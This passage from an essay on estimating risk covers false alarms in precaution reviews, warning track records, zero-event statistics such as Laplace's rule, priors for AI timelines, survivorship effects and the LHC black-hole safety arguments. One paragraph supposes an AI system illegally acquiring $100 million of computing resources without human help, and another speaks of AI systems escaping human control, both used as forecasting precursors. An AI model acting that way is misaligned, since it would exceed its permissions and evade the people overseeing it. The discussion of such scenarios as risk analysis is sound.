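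The share of false alarms also depends on the unresolved cases. It is hard to show that something is harmless, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. If all 32 unresolved alarms and all 11 unregulated ones were false, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 47, or from 5% to 53% of the list. The 88 cases are compatible with both figures, though neither is a believable estimate.

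The review collected only warnings that critics had already attacked as false alarms, and most came from four works. It therefore omits warnings that everyone accepts, as well as false ones that were discredited before anyone wrote about them. A list of alleged false alarms should contain more false alarms than a typical set of warnings, so it is striking that 28 of the risks were real. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies call real hazards false alarms as a deliberate strategy.

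Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, doubts the review's figure of 28. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he welcomes the idea of checking the record but objects that the review's criteria can label a risk real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, he says the review counted the lack of a known safe threshold, or a company's contamination of its own product, as a reason to call a risk real. He says it also treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, and statistical associations as proven causes.

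Classification errors could greatly change the estimate of how many of the 88 risks were real. Suppose the criteria correctly label 60% of real risks as real. If they also label 10% of nonexistent risks as real, 28 "real" verdicts would imply that about 44% of the 88 risks were real. If they mislabel 30% of nonexistent risks, the figure drops to about 6%.

Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. They set out their criteria so that others can repeat the exercise, and they remain confident because they looked at so many cases. Their openness is to their credit, but the number of cases doesn't help if the same lenient criteria apply to all of them.

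Acid rain shows what a "real" verdict can mean. Critics had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that acid rain had damaged some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. The review therefore calls the risk real. This is a fair verdict on the mechanism, but it leaves open whether the damage was anywhere near as large as people had feared. The equivalent for the chemist's memo would be finding kidney damage among people in a few very damp houses.

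The review concludes that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution, but its cases may also understate how often precaution would produce them. Hansen and Tickner explain that American and European agencies have to clear many legal hurdles before they can regulate, which keeps false positives rare. If so, the four cases come from agencies that demanded a lot of evidence. Agencies that followed the precautionary principle more closely would act on less evidence and would presumably make this kind of mistake more often. The extra mistakes may be worth accepting, since missed hazards can do far more harm, but the 88 cases don't show how much harm those mistakes would do.

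### Thirty-one warnings in hindsight

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to the analyst's question because he started with warnings. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he studied 31 health warnings about technology that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971. Edward Lawless had compiled the list in 1977. It includes fluoridated water, birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests, thalidomide and asbestos. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a talk by Mazur, also mentions the last two.

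Mazur chose old cases so that he could judge each warning by what scientists had learned in the thirty years since. He knew that some would call this approach untenable because opposing experts can disagree for decades, often along ideological lines. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that he counted 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, so 58% were true. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could range from about 41% to 74%.

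The verdicts also depend on who is judging. Seven of the 88 alleged false alarms in the European review came from Mazur's book, and the review accepted none of the seven as a false positive. It calls mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate real risks, and it sets aside Chemical Mace and laundry detergents because no regulator acted. The cranberry scare of 1959 concerned berries treated with a supposedly carcinogenic weedkiller. The review considers that alarm unresolved, whereas Resources describes it as false.

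Mazur asked whether people at the time could have told the true warnings from the false ones. The best sign was the source, since warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. True warnings were also more likely to have appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares, perhaps because journalists and readers accept weaker evidence when they are already frightened.

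The analyst could turn the source of a warning into a likelihood ratio, but "twice as often" and a total of 18 to 13 aren't enough to calculate it, because the ratio also depends on how many warnings came from scientists. The table shows three splits that fit both facts. Apart from the totals, its counts are invented.

| Warnings from scientists | True among these | True among the rest | Ratio for a scientific source | Ratio for any other source |
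|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 31 | 11 of 12 | 7 of 19 | 7.9 | 0.42 |
| 15 of 31 | 12 of 15 | 6 of 16 | 2.9 | 0.43 |
| 20 of 31 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 11 | 2.2 | 0.27 |

The ratio of 7.9 depends on a single false warning from a scientist, so a cautious analyst would use about 3. This would raise the probability that a warning is right from 10% to 25%. She shouldn't also apply the 3 to the chemist's memo, because the ratio of 50 already assumed that a competent chemist wrote it.

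Even a good sign can fail in an important case. Both of Mazur's signs would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about the insecticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, yet DDT did harm a wide range of wildlife. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her book came out soon after the cranberry alarm and the thalidomide disaster.

Mazur found that warnings hyped by journalists or campaigners were about as likely to be true as other warnings. Hype therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and an alarming tone by itself is no reason to believe a warning or to doubt it. Adam Thierer, whose views *Knowledge Problem* presents in *How Fear Affects Policy*, uses the term "threat inflation" for frightening rhetoric that makes false or greatly exaggerated claims about the harm a new technology could do. He is surely right that this happens and that it can divert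 money from real dangers, but nobody can identify threat inflation until they know how large the danger is.

The 58% is much too high for the chemist's memo. Lawless listed warnings that had grown into national controversies, and most memos never get that far. If editors and other scientists weed out the weakest warnings, those that become famous will be true more often than those an agency receives in the mail. But his list also leaves out true warnings that nobody listened to. According to a review of Mazur in *Choice*, a journal for librarians, no comparable study exists of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped but later proved true. Mazur also counted a warning as true if the threat to health was real, whereas the chemist makes the much stronger claim that there will be more than ten thousand cases within ten years.

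### Whether predictions of doom always fail

Predictions that humanity is about to end have the worst record, since every one whose deadline has passed has failed. Some people take this as a reason to dismiss new ones. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post on answering this argument when it is used against warnings about AI, grants that the argument has some force but calls it a weak induction. The post gives the number of horses and mules in the United States as an example of a trend that broke. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to write down a prediction of extinction that came true.

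The failures mostly show how readily people predict the end of the world when it isn't coming. Suppose a preacher predicts it every January. He would do this whether or not a disaster was coming, so his prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who thought the chance of disaster that year was 0.1% should still think so after hearing him. A thousand failed prophecies can make the next one worthless as evidence, but they don't make it evidence of safety. If a geologist with good instruments then gives the same warning for different reasons, the preacher's record has no bearing on her warning.

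Will Petillo writes in his post that most doomsday claims have been religious and only a few have had the support of many relevant experts. He lists four of these from memory. He counts Malthus's prediction of overpopulation and famine as false, though it wasn't quite a prediction of doom. He counts the ozone hole and nuclear war as real dangers that international cooperation averted, and thinks the warnings about climate change would probably have come true if people had done nothing. He concludes that expert warnings of doom have usually been right, and argues that people should therefore assume by default that the risk of extinction from AI is real.

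Petillo sensibly separates experts from prophets, which fits Mazur's finding about sources. The rest of his argument is weaker. His four cases, recalled from memory, are a very small sample, as he admits, and he scores them generously. The evidence that some chemicals destroy ozone is excellent, but it doesn't show that the damage would have killed everyone. His list supports the view that experts who warn of a global danger have usually found something real, but it can't establish a default for AI because it doesn't show how often such dangers threaten extinction.

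A commenter on the post preferred to use machines that people have built as the reference class. Nearly all of them have flaws, and many break as soon as somebody runs them at full power. Inventors have also long promised that this time will be different. An AI system that could defeat humanity would have to work extraordinarily well from the start, so the commenter thought the disaster possible but couldn't see how anyone could be 90% sure of it. This is a reasonable objection to 90%, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 20% and 0.2%. It also applies less to systems that people keep repairing and improving.

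In another LessWrong discussion, people looked for old arguments that were persuasive on paper but sounded wild to most people, and checked how they had turned out. They wanted to estimate how often such arguments proved right and apply that percentage to the argument for AI doom. One participant proposed Bertrand Russell's Cold War argument that nuclear weapons left humanity only three possible futures: extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government. None of these has happened, so anyone who rejected Russell's argument on the gut feeling that things would go on as before would have been right.

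The participants disagreed about how to score even this one case. One objected that people can only look back on Russell's argument in a world that survived, which makes it look worse than it was. Another answered that Russell had also allowed for two futures with survivors, one under a world government and one among ruins. Neither happened, so his list of possibilities was incomplete. That answer is correct about the argument as Russell stated it, but it doesn't follow that the danger of nuclear war was imaginary. The first participant thought Russell's fear may have helped to prevent one. Scoring the warning as "false" would leave this out, and the participants had found too few other cases to calculate a percentage.

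### Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

If people act on a true warning, the harm may never come, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. Suppose that 40 of 100 warnings are true. Governments act on 30 of the true ones and prevent the harm each time, but the other ten disasters happen. Governments also act on 20 of the 60 false warnings. Someone who counts only disasters will conclude that 10% of the warnings were right, which is below the true rate of 40%. Someone who also counts all 50 warnings that governments acted on will get 60%, which is too high.

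Nitrites in cured meat are one example. Manufacturers use them to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known carcinogens. The US government considered a ban, but nobody had a substitute that worked as well against botulism. In 1978 the government ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after government monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. The nitrite left in cured meat later fell to about a fifth of its former level.

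Two critics, Lieberman and Kwon, later put nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner reply that government and industry had managed the risk sensibly. The health of people who ate the new bacon can't settle this, since they would have stayed well whether or not the old bacon was dangerous. The chemistry is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the government did afterwards. It supports the warning about the mechanism, but we can't work out from it how many cancers the old bacon would have caused.

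In other cases, we can check a warning by looking at people the precaution didn't reach. About 160 million Americans went without the swine flu vaccine in 1976, and the disease didn't return in other countries either, so the vaccine can't be the reason it stayed away. Chemists could confirm the ozone warning another way, by studying the reactions directly.

The building-safety agency may face the same difficulty. If it bans the flame retardant at once and strips it out of every house, it will probably never find out whether the chemist was right, and the case won't help the next analyst estimate how often such warnings are true. The agency could avoid this by testing the dust in a few hundred damp homes before the builders remove the insulation.

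## Harms that have never happened

The analyst found two outbreaks among her 500 additives. For many warnings the count is zero, so the observed rate is also zero, however many cases there are. Using that rate as the prior violates Cromwell's rule, and the harm may be too rare to have happened yet.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary wards. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest or come to any other harm. The risk is clearly low, but 100 patients can't show that it is zero. If each patient had a 1% chance of a cardiac arrest, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 patients.

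### Three numbers from one clean record

If n patients in a row have come to no harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk per patient at about 3/n. For 100 patients, the limit is 3%. The rule works because, if the risk per patient is p, the chance that n patients in a row come to no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a particular complication. The upper limit would be too pessimistic as a best guess.

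Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess, but it needs a prior. Laplace treated every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The unknown risk is then a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and each patient can be represented by another random point. A patient is harmed if their point lands to the left of the risk. After 100 unharmed patients, the risk must be the leftmost of 101 points. Those points divide the line into 102 gaps, and the next patient's point is equally likely to land in any of them. Only one gap lies to the left of the risk, so the chance of harm is 1 in 102, or about 1%. In general, after s events in n trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the formula behind Freedonia's 2% chance of a record summer.

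The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, which suits events that are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. It gives an estimate of (s + ½)/(n + 1), or about 0.5% after 100 patients without harm. Laplace's rule is equivalent to starting the count with two imaginary patients, one harmed and one unharmed, and Jeffreys's is equivalent to starting with half of each.

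| Trials without an event | Jeffreys | Laplace | Rule of three (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three assume that somebody would have noticed the harm. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious problems, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the hospital's staff notice only one harmful event in five, the 3% limit applies to noticed events, and the limit for all events is 15%. For the same reason, the retardant's forty years without a reported illness may be much weaker evidence of safety than forty years in which people looked carefully for illness and found none.

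### What to count and when to start

Each patient is a natural trial, but for the retardant the analyst has to choose a unit of time. After n trials without an event, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one event in the next m trials at m/(n + m + 1). Forty years without an outbreak therefore imply a 10/51 chance, or about 20%, of an outbreak in the next ten. Counting in months also gives 20%, and counting in decades gives 17%, so the choice of unit hardly matters here.

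The choices of exposure unit and start date matter more. If builders have recently installed so much of the retardant that the next ten years will bring as much exposure as the last forty, counting house-years raises the answer to about 50%. If the analyst counts only the ten years since the first of these houses became damp, she gets 10/21, or 48%.

All of these figures are far too high given her base rate of 0.1% per decade. Laplace's rule would have given a new additive a 50% chance of causing an outbreak in its first year, and forty years without an outbreak don't lower that estimate enough.

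### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops a version of the rule that fixes this. It deals with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. The method also applies to other events that have never happened, including harms. If the field began in 1956, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 64 years by the end of 2020, and Laplace's rule would give them a 20% chance of succeeding by 2036.

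Davidson thought this was too high, because the same rule would have given them a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first ten. With months as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. His version has four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first attempt;
- the number of virtual successes, which sets how fast the estimate falls after each failure (1 in Laplace's rule, ½ in Jeffreys's);
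- the date when counting starts;
- the definition of a trial.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule sets N to 2. Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability of AGI was 1/300 per year. By the end of 2020 the annual probability had fallen to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

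He got the 1/300 from reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked successes. Another was well-known mathematical conjectures, which each have about a 1 in 170 chance per year of being resolved. A third was inventions that transformed work and society, which are so rare that he put AGI's yearly chance below 1 in 130. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

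| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start date matters less as the first-trial probability falls, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades in which nothing happened. The definition of a trial still matters. When Davidson defined trials by growth in researcher-years instead of by calendar years, his central estimate doubled to 8%. When he used growth in computing power, it reached 15%. Both were growing quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain many trials. His final estimate was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

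He says he set the weights on these versions by intuition. He also left out all evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, so his 8% is a prior in the strict sense. Anyone who used it today without accounting for AI progress since 2021 would ignore most of what is now known.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, objects that a "first trial" isn't a clear enough event to have a sensible probability. The objection holds if the first trial is taken literally as the year 1956. But with one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, which people can compare with how long other projects took.

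For the retardant, the analyst already has a good reference class. Her 1 in 1,000 per decade is about 1 in 10,000 per year. If she uses that as the first-trial probability, forty years without an outbreak barely change her estimate for the next ten years, which stays at about 0.1%. Laplace's 20% came entirely from assuming that she knew nothing about additives.

### Leaving room for "never"

Laplace's rule implies that any event will eventually happen if the trials continue. After 100 trials without the event, the chance of it happening in the next 100 is 50%, and in the next 10,000 it is 99%. These figures are the same whether the event is a cardiac arrest or the insulation turning into gold. Davidson's version has the same defect, though the probability rises more slowly. If the first-trial probability is above zero, the chance that the event eventually happens still approaches 100% as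 the trials continue.

An analyst can fix this by assigning some prior probability to the event being impossible. Suppose the analyst assigns 20% to impossibility and spreads the other 80% as Laplace did. A run of 100 clean trials is certain if the event is impossible, but has only a 1 in 101 chance under Laplace's prior. After such a run, the probability that the event is impossible rises from 20% to 96%, and the chance that it ever happens falls below 4%.

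That change is large mostly because Laplace's prior made the event very likely to happen early. Davidson also tried starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 years without AGI raised the probability of impossibility only to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the probability of impossibility rose to 67%. He took this as a reason to distrust such high first-trial probabilities, since a few decades of failure shouldn't persuade anyone that a goal is unreachable.

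In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, as nuclear weapons might have done if anyone could have made one at home from common materials. People have drawn many balls and none has been black, but the urn could still contain one, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

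Suppose someone thinks two urns are equally likely. One has no black balls, and in the other 1 ball in 100 is black. If people have made 200 major inventions without drawing a black ball, the second urn had about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of producing that result. The odds of the second urn fall from 1:1 to 0.13:1, a probability of about 12%. The next invention then has a 0.12% chance of being a black ball, and the next 200 have about a 10% chance of including one.

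If only 1 ball in 10,000 in the second urn were black, that urn would have a 98% chance of producing the same clean record, and its probability would fall only from 50% to 49.5%. A clean record is good evidence against an urn with many black balls but almost no evidence against an urn with a few.

Applying Laplace's rule to the urn raises the same problem of deciding what counts as a trial. If each year is one draw and counting starts with the first farmers 10,000 years ago, the chance of a black ball in the next century is about 1%. If counting starts with the Industrial Revolution 250 years ago, the chance is 28%. If each invention is one draw instead, and the next century brings ten times as many inventions as all of history so far, the chance is 91%. These figures mostly show that the rule is a poor guide when the user has to choose what to count. The urn also assumes that future inventions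 come from the same mixture as past ones, which is doubtful if people can now make kinds of things that nobody could make before.

### Whether quiet years are evidence

A LessWrong essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that for some dangers a clean record is no evidence either way. It calls a probability canonical if the available data would lead all reasonable scientific frameworks to roughly the same figure. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers can track asteroids and correct their estimates without waiting for a collision. The essay claims that the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI is non-canonical, because another year without one fits a model that predicts a later disaster as well as it fits a model that predicts none. By this reasoning, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so an optimist and a pessimist would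 both keep their priors even after a thousand safe years.

Whether this is right depends on how probable the years without harm are under each of the two models. For example, a pessimist might think the danger is 10% per year, an optimist might think it is 0.1%, and an onlooker might initially consider them equally likely to be right.

If both the pessimist and the optimist mean a constant danger that is already present, quiet years are evidence against the pessimist's view. Ten quiet years had a 35% chance on the pessimist's view and a 99% chance on the optimist's, a likelihood ratio of 0.35. The onlooker's probability for the pessimist's view therefore falls to 26% after ten quiet years and to about 0.003% after a hundred.

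But the two sides may agree that there is no danger until some threshold and disagree only about what happens beyond it. The chemist might say that the retardant is harmless until the insulation is thirty years old. If every treated house is younger than that, he and his critics both expect no illness yet, so the likelihood ratio for a record without illness is exactly 1, however long the record is.

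People often can't tell whether they have passed the threshold. The middle row of the table assumes that both sides assign a 50% chance that the danger was present the whole time and a 50% chance that it still lies ahead.

| When the danger begins | Pessimist's view after 10 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Already present | 26% | 0.003% |
| 50% chance that it was present throughout | 40% | 34% |
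| Only past a threshold nobody has reached | 50% | 50% |

In the middle case, the first ten years without harm are some evidence against the pessimist's claim. The next ninety add little, because by then the onlooker has mostly concluded that, if the pessimist is right, the threshold has not yet been reached.

The essay is therefore right about the last row but wrong to generalise from it. Its mathematical appendix correctly shows that priors dominate if the evidence can't separate the models, but it doesn't identify which dangers meet that condition. Many warnings about AI do belong in the last row, because they concern systems more capable than any that exist. An optimist who cites past quiet years against such a warning is using evidence that the pessimist also predicted. But a pessimist who claims that the danger has already begun can't keep dismissing the quiet years that follow.

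The essay also points out that evidence other than years without a catastrophe can widen disagreement. If a company's new AI model finds many unknown security holes, one person may raise their estimate of the risk because they conclude that these systems are escaping human control, while another may lower theirs because they expect the scare to bring regulation in time. People who quote different percentages may also be estimating different events, because a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential is hard to define. No finite period of history can confirm such a loss, since humanity might still recover later.

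Its remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. For a new pandemic, that could be sustained transmission between people. For AI, it could be a system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human help. If the pessimist gives the precursor a 50% chance of appearing within ten years and the optimist gives it 5%, its appearance has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the pessimist's favour. If ten years pass without it, the ratio is about 0.53, which favours the optimist. For the retardant, an obvious precursor is the appearance of the breakdown product in household dust.

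Researchers can also use precursors to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates for hazards that might end civilisation or humanity. Some researchers broke an unprecedented event into steps that each had precedents, then multiplied the probabilities. Others studied near misses, which are more common than disasters. Researchers using the same method can still disagree. Two groups estimated the chance that experiments on influenza would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

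### Records that only survivors can read

Nobody can observe the past extinction of their own kind, so any species that studies its history will find that it survived, whether it was safe or very lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) concludes that this selection effect erases or heavily skews what people can infer from the Earth's record of catastrophes. Beard and colleagues call the resulting gap an "anthropic shadow" and find that most estimates ignore it.

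Survival can still be evidence of safety despite this effect. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where a species has a 99% chance of surviving to write history, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it has a 1% chance. About 990 safe planets and 10 dangerous ones will have historians, so a historian who knows only that her species survived can be 99% confident that her planet is safe. But if the planets are either all safe or all dangerous, some historians will exist in either case, and all of them will see a clean record. Seeing one herself then doesn't help her tell which case is true, unless she counts the mere fact that she exists as evidence, and philosophers disagree about whether she should.

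*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports Ord's argument that humanity's long survival implies a very low extinction risk per century from natural causes. If humans have lasted about 2,000 centuries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% per century, provided that survival counts as an ordinary observation. Ord doesn't apply the argument straightforwardly to pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how they arise and spread. The argument is even weaker for technologies that are a few decades old.

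*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes a way to set a limit on how often cosmic accidents destroy planets, without using our own survival as evidence. The four billion years that life has lasted on Earth can't rule out even the hypothesis that such accidents typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years, because we could only be observing from a region that had escaped.

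We can estimate the risk of some catastrophes by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. These observations limit how likely most of the proposed accidents can be. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Because it would spread at the speed of light, we could not see it coming or observe what it had already destroyed.

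Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate a limit on how often vacuum decay occurs. If it destroyed regions of space at random about once every billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied the estimated rate of planet formation at each date by the chance that a region had survived until then, and calculated how often an observer would find a planet as young as the Earth. They ruled out an average interval between catastrophes of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

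The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of this argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the rate. Kent is right about asteroids, and the extended paper credits him with finding loopholes. It relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also destroy regions where no planet had formed yet.

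The limit applies to accidents that happen at the same rate whatever people do. Tegmark and Bostrom extend it to particle accelerators, on the assumption that natural collisions do the same thing far more often. They say it doesn't generally cover disasters that new technology makes possible, such as engineered microbes. Old stars and neighbouring planets provide no record of such disasters.

The problem is milder and easier to fix for smaller harms. If ten thousand people developed kidney disease, plenty of others would be left to count the cases. But if residents who fall ill tend to move out of damp houses, a survey of current residents will find mostly healthy people even if the chemist is right, so the analyst should trace former residents too.

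## Very small probabilities and very large harms

Suppose the retardant's manufacturer answers the chemist's memo with a technical report that puts the chance of a large outbreak at one in a billion. The analyst can't find a mistake in it. She still shouldn't adopt the figure, because it holds only if the report is right, and technical reports are wrong far more often than one time in a billion.

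### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for correcting such figures. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, the only one of these numbers that a safety report gives. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, and that the chance of a serious flaw and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw are each one in a thousand. The first product is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

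If the manufacturer revised its figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total probability would still be about one in a million. Correcting for doubt about the argument matters only for extreme figures, and an estimate of 10% would stay at about 10%. Such doubt can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but nearly any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

The hardest number to set is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is flawed. A flaw would only remove a reason for thinking the retardant safe, so the analyst can use roughly the probability she had before she read the report. If that was 0.85%, and she gives the report a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, her total probability of disaster is about 1 in 12,000. The report has lowered her estimate by a factor of a hundred, whereas taking it at face value would have lowered it by a factor of more than eight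 million.

Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true error rate is presumably higher. But a report on a possible catastrophe gets more checking than an ordinary paper, and physics may be less prone to error than medicine, so the retraction rate is only a rough guide.

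An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

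Some tiny probabilities are reliable. A lottery company can trust a figure of one in a hundred million because it knows how the draw works and can check its predictions against many earlier draws. Safety analysts seldom have either advantage when they assess something new.

Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the risk really is one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that it is one in a million still brings the overall risk to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate.

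### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would sink into the Earth and swallow it. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC can't make one, because gravity between single particles is far too weak. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might be able to make one.

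CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, commissioned a safety review. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) first argues that any such black hole would disappear almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and one this small should last about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) concedes that Hawking's original derivation used assumptions that appear to be invalid, although physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. A more general argument from quantum mechanics is that if ordinary particles can combine to make a black hole, it should be able to break up into ordinary particles again.

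Both papers then suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most would carry an electric charge, because the particles that form them do. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> times with at least the energy of an LHC collision, which is equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Earth would have stopped any charged black holes these collisions produced, and it has suffered no visible harm.

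This argument might not apply to a neutral black hole. One made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it could pass through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay, because the two beams meet head-on. However, a black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to the one that makes it decay, so it is hard to see how one could be both neutral and stable.

Giddings and Mangano considered that case anyway, using white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers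 can still see. The two ranges overlap, so no distance remains at which the Earth would be in danger. The calculation assumes the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. Because it relies on distant stars, it avoids most of the selection effect from our planet's survival.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the case in which the previous ones fail. The benefit depends on how independent the arguments are. In the table, each of three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the chance of disaster if all three fail is 1 in 1,000.

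| How the arguments fail | Chance that all three fail | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Two always fail together, the third independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| A shared error, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, defeats all three | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |

The top row is too optimistic for the LHC because the arguments share assumptions. Those about decay and charge both depend on quantum theory near a black hole, and those about charge and dense stars both depend on counts of cosmic rays. Still, the argument from dense stars is a check on the theory of decay, since it uses well-tested physics at larger scales and holds even if Hawking was wrong about decay.

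*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano mentioned figures below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk at Oxford. Such a figure may fairly summarize what the physics implies if the physics is correct. It is far too low as an overall probability, because it would require near-certainty that the safety arguments share no mistake.

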